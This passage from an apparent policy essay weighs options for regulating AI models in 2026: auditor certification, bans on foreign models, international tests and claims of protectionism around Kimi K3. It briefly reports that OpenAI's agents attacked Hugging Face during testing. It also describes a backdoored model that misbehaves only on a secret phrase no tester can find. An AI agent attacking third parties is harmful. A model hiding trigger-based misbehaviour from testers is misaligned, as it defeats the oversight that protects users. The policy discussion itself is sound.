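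It matters who runs the tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, while the proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors. The auditors would need access and income that don't depend on the developer they are checking, as the 737 MAX case showed.

Cloud companies and ordinary businesses would comply with certification because they have something to lose, but a criminal with a downloaded copy would not. Open-weight models therefore have to be checked before publication. Certification would also not have prevented the July attack, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. Preventing another would take rules for how developers run dangerous tests, just as preventing an explosion at an airbag factory takes workplace safety law rather than crash tests.

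The cases give the weakest support to bans on foreign models. A ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using Chinese models, while attackers could still download them. It would punish careful Chinese developers along with careless ones, removing the incentive for either to meet American standards. American developers would also face less pressure to make their agents reliable. When the 1981 limit on Japanese cars similarly reduced competition for American carmakers, GM made no significant progress on reliability.

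A narrow ban makes more sense for military systems. A developer could in theory train a model to behave badly only when its input contains a secret phrase, and no tester could try every phrase. Aircraft makers faced a similar problem with the falsely documented titanium, which they could not clear by testing alone.

Agreed international tests would be the best of the four options for misuse and loss of control, because copies cross borders, but they are also the hardest to arrange. In September 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI by November, but their summit produced no major breakthrough (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Separately, Finland and Norway are leading a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that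 20 other countries have signed it and the EU supports it, but that the United States resists international rules.

As with the WHO's list, developers would need to lose customers if they failed an international AI test. Both governments could, for example, bar cloud companies from hosting models that fail. Each country would also have to let outsiders examine models it regards as strategic assets. Testing could start with open-weight models, which anyone can already examine, but the most capable models are closed.

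### Do safety rules protect American companies?

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American officials discussed import restrictions, emergency powers and warning letters. Just Security argues that safety is "a smokescreen for protectionism" when Chinese open-weight models are called too risky but American ones are accepted. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that large American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models cut into their commercial lead.

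American companies were divided. On 22 July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that denying startups these models would "function as a tax on intelligence". Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others defended open-weight models in a letter, according to the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy institute. The coalition argues, according to another article from CEPA, that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that open ones let more people find and fix faults. These companies have commercial interests too, since startups want cheap models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

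Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined the appeal against restrictions, so leading American developers were not united behind protection. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted measures to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. It also supported safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

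The dangers do not depend on who benefits from the rules. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face regardless of the price of Kimi K3, and California's suit shows that safety law can be costly for an American company. A commercial motive behind a rule is still a good reason to examine its details. One useful check is whether the rule would treat an American model with the same test results the same way. Just Security's proposal passes this check, but the federal purchasing bans fail it, so supporters of the bans have to defend them on grounds of espionage or sabotage instead of product safety.

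Governments could keep the cost of audits from favouring large companies by paying for the tests, as the United States already does when CAISI evaluates a Chinese model.

American officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Moonshot denied this, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the dates made it unlikely that the Anthropic model had contributed much. Even if the accusation is true, copying would not by itself make Kimi K3 more dangerous to use, so the dispute needs to be treated separately from safety. Just Security argues that an American company with such a complaint should take it to the International Trade Commission, which can already bar infringing imports without any finding about safety.
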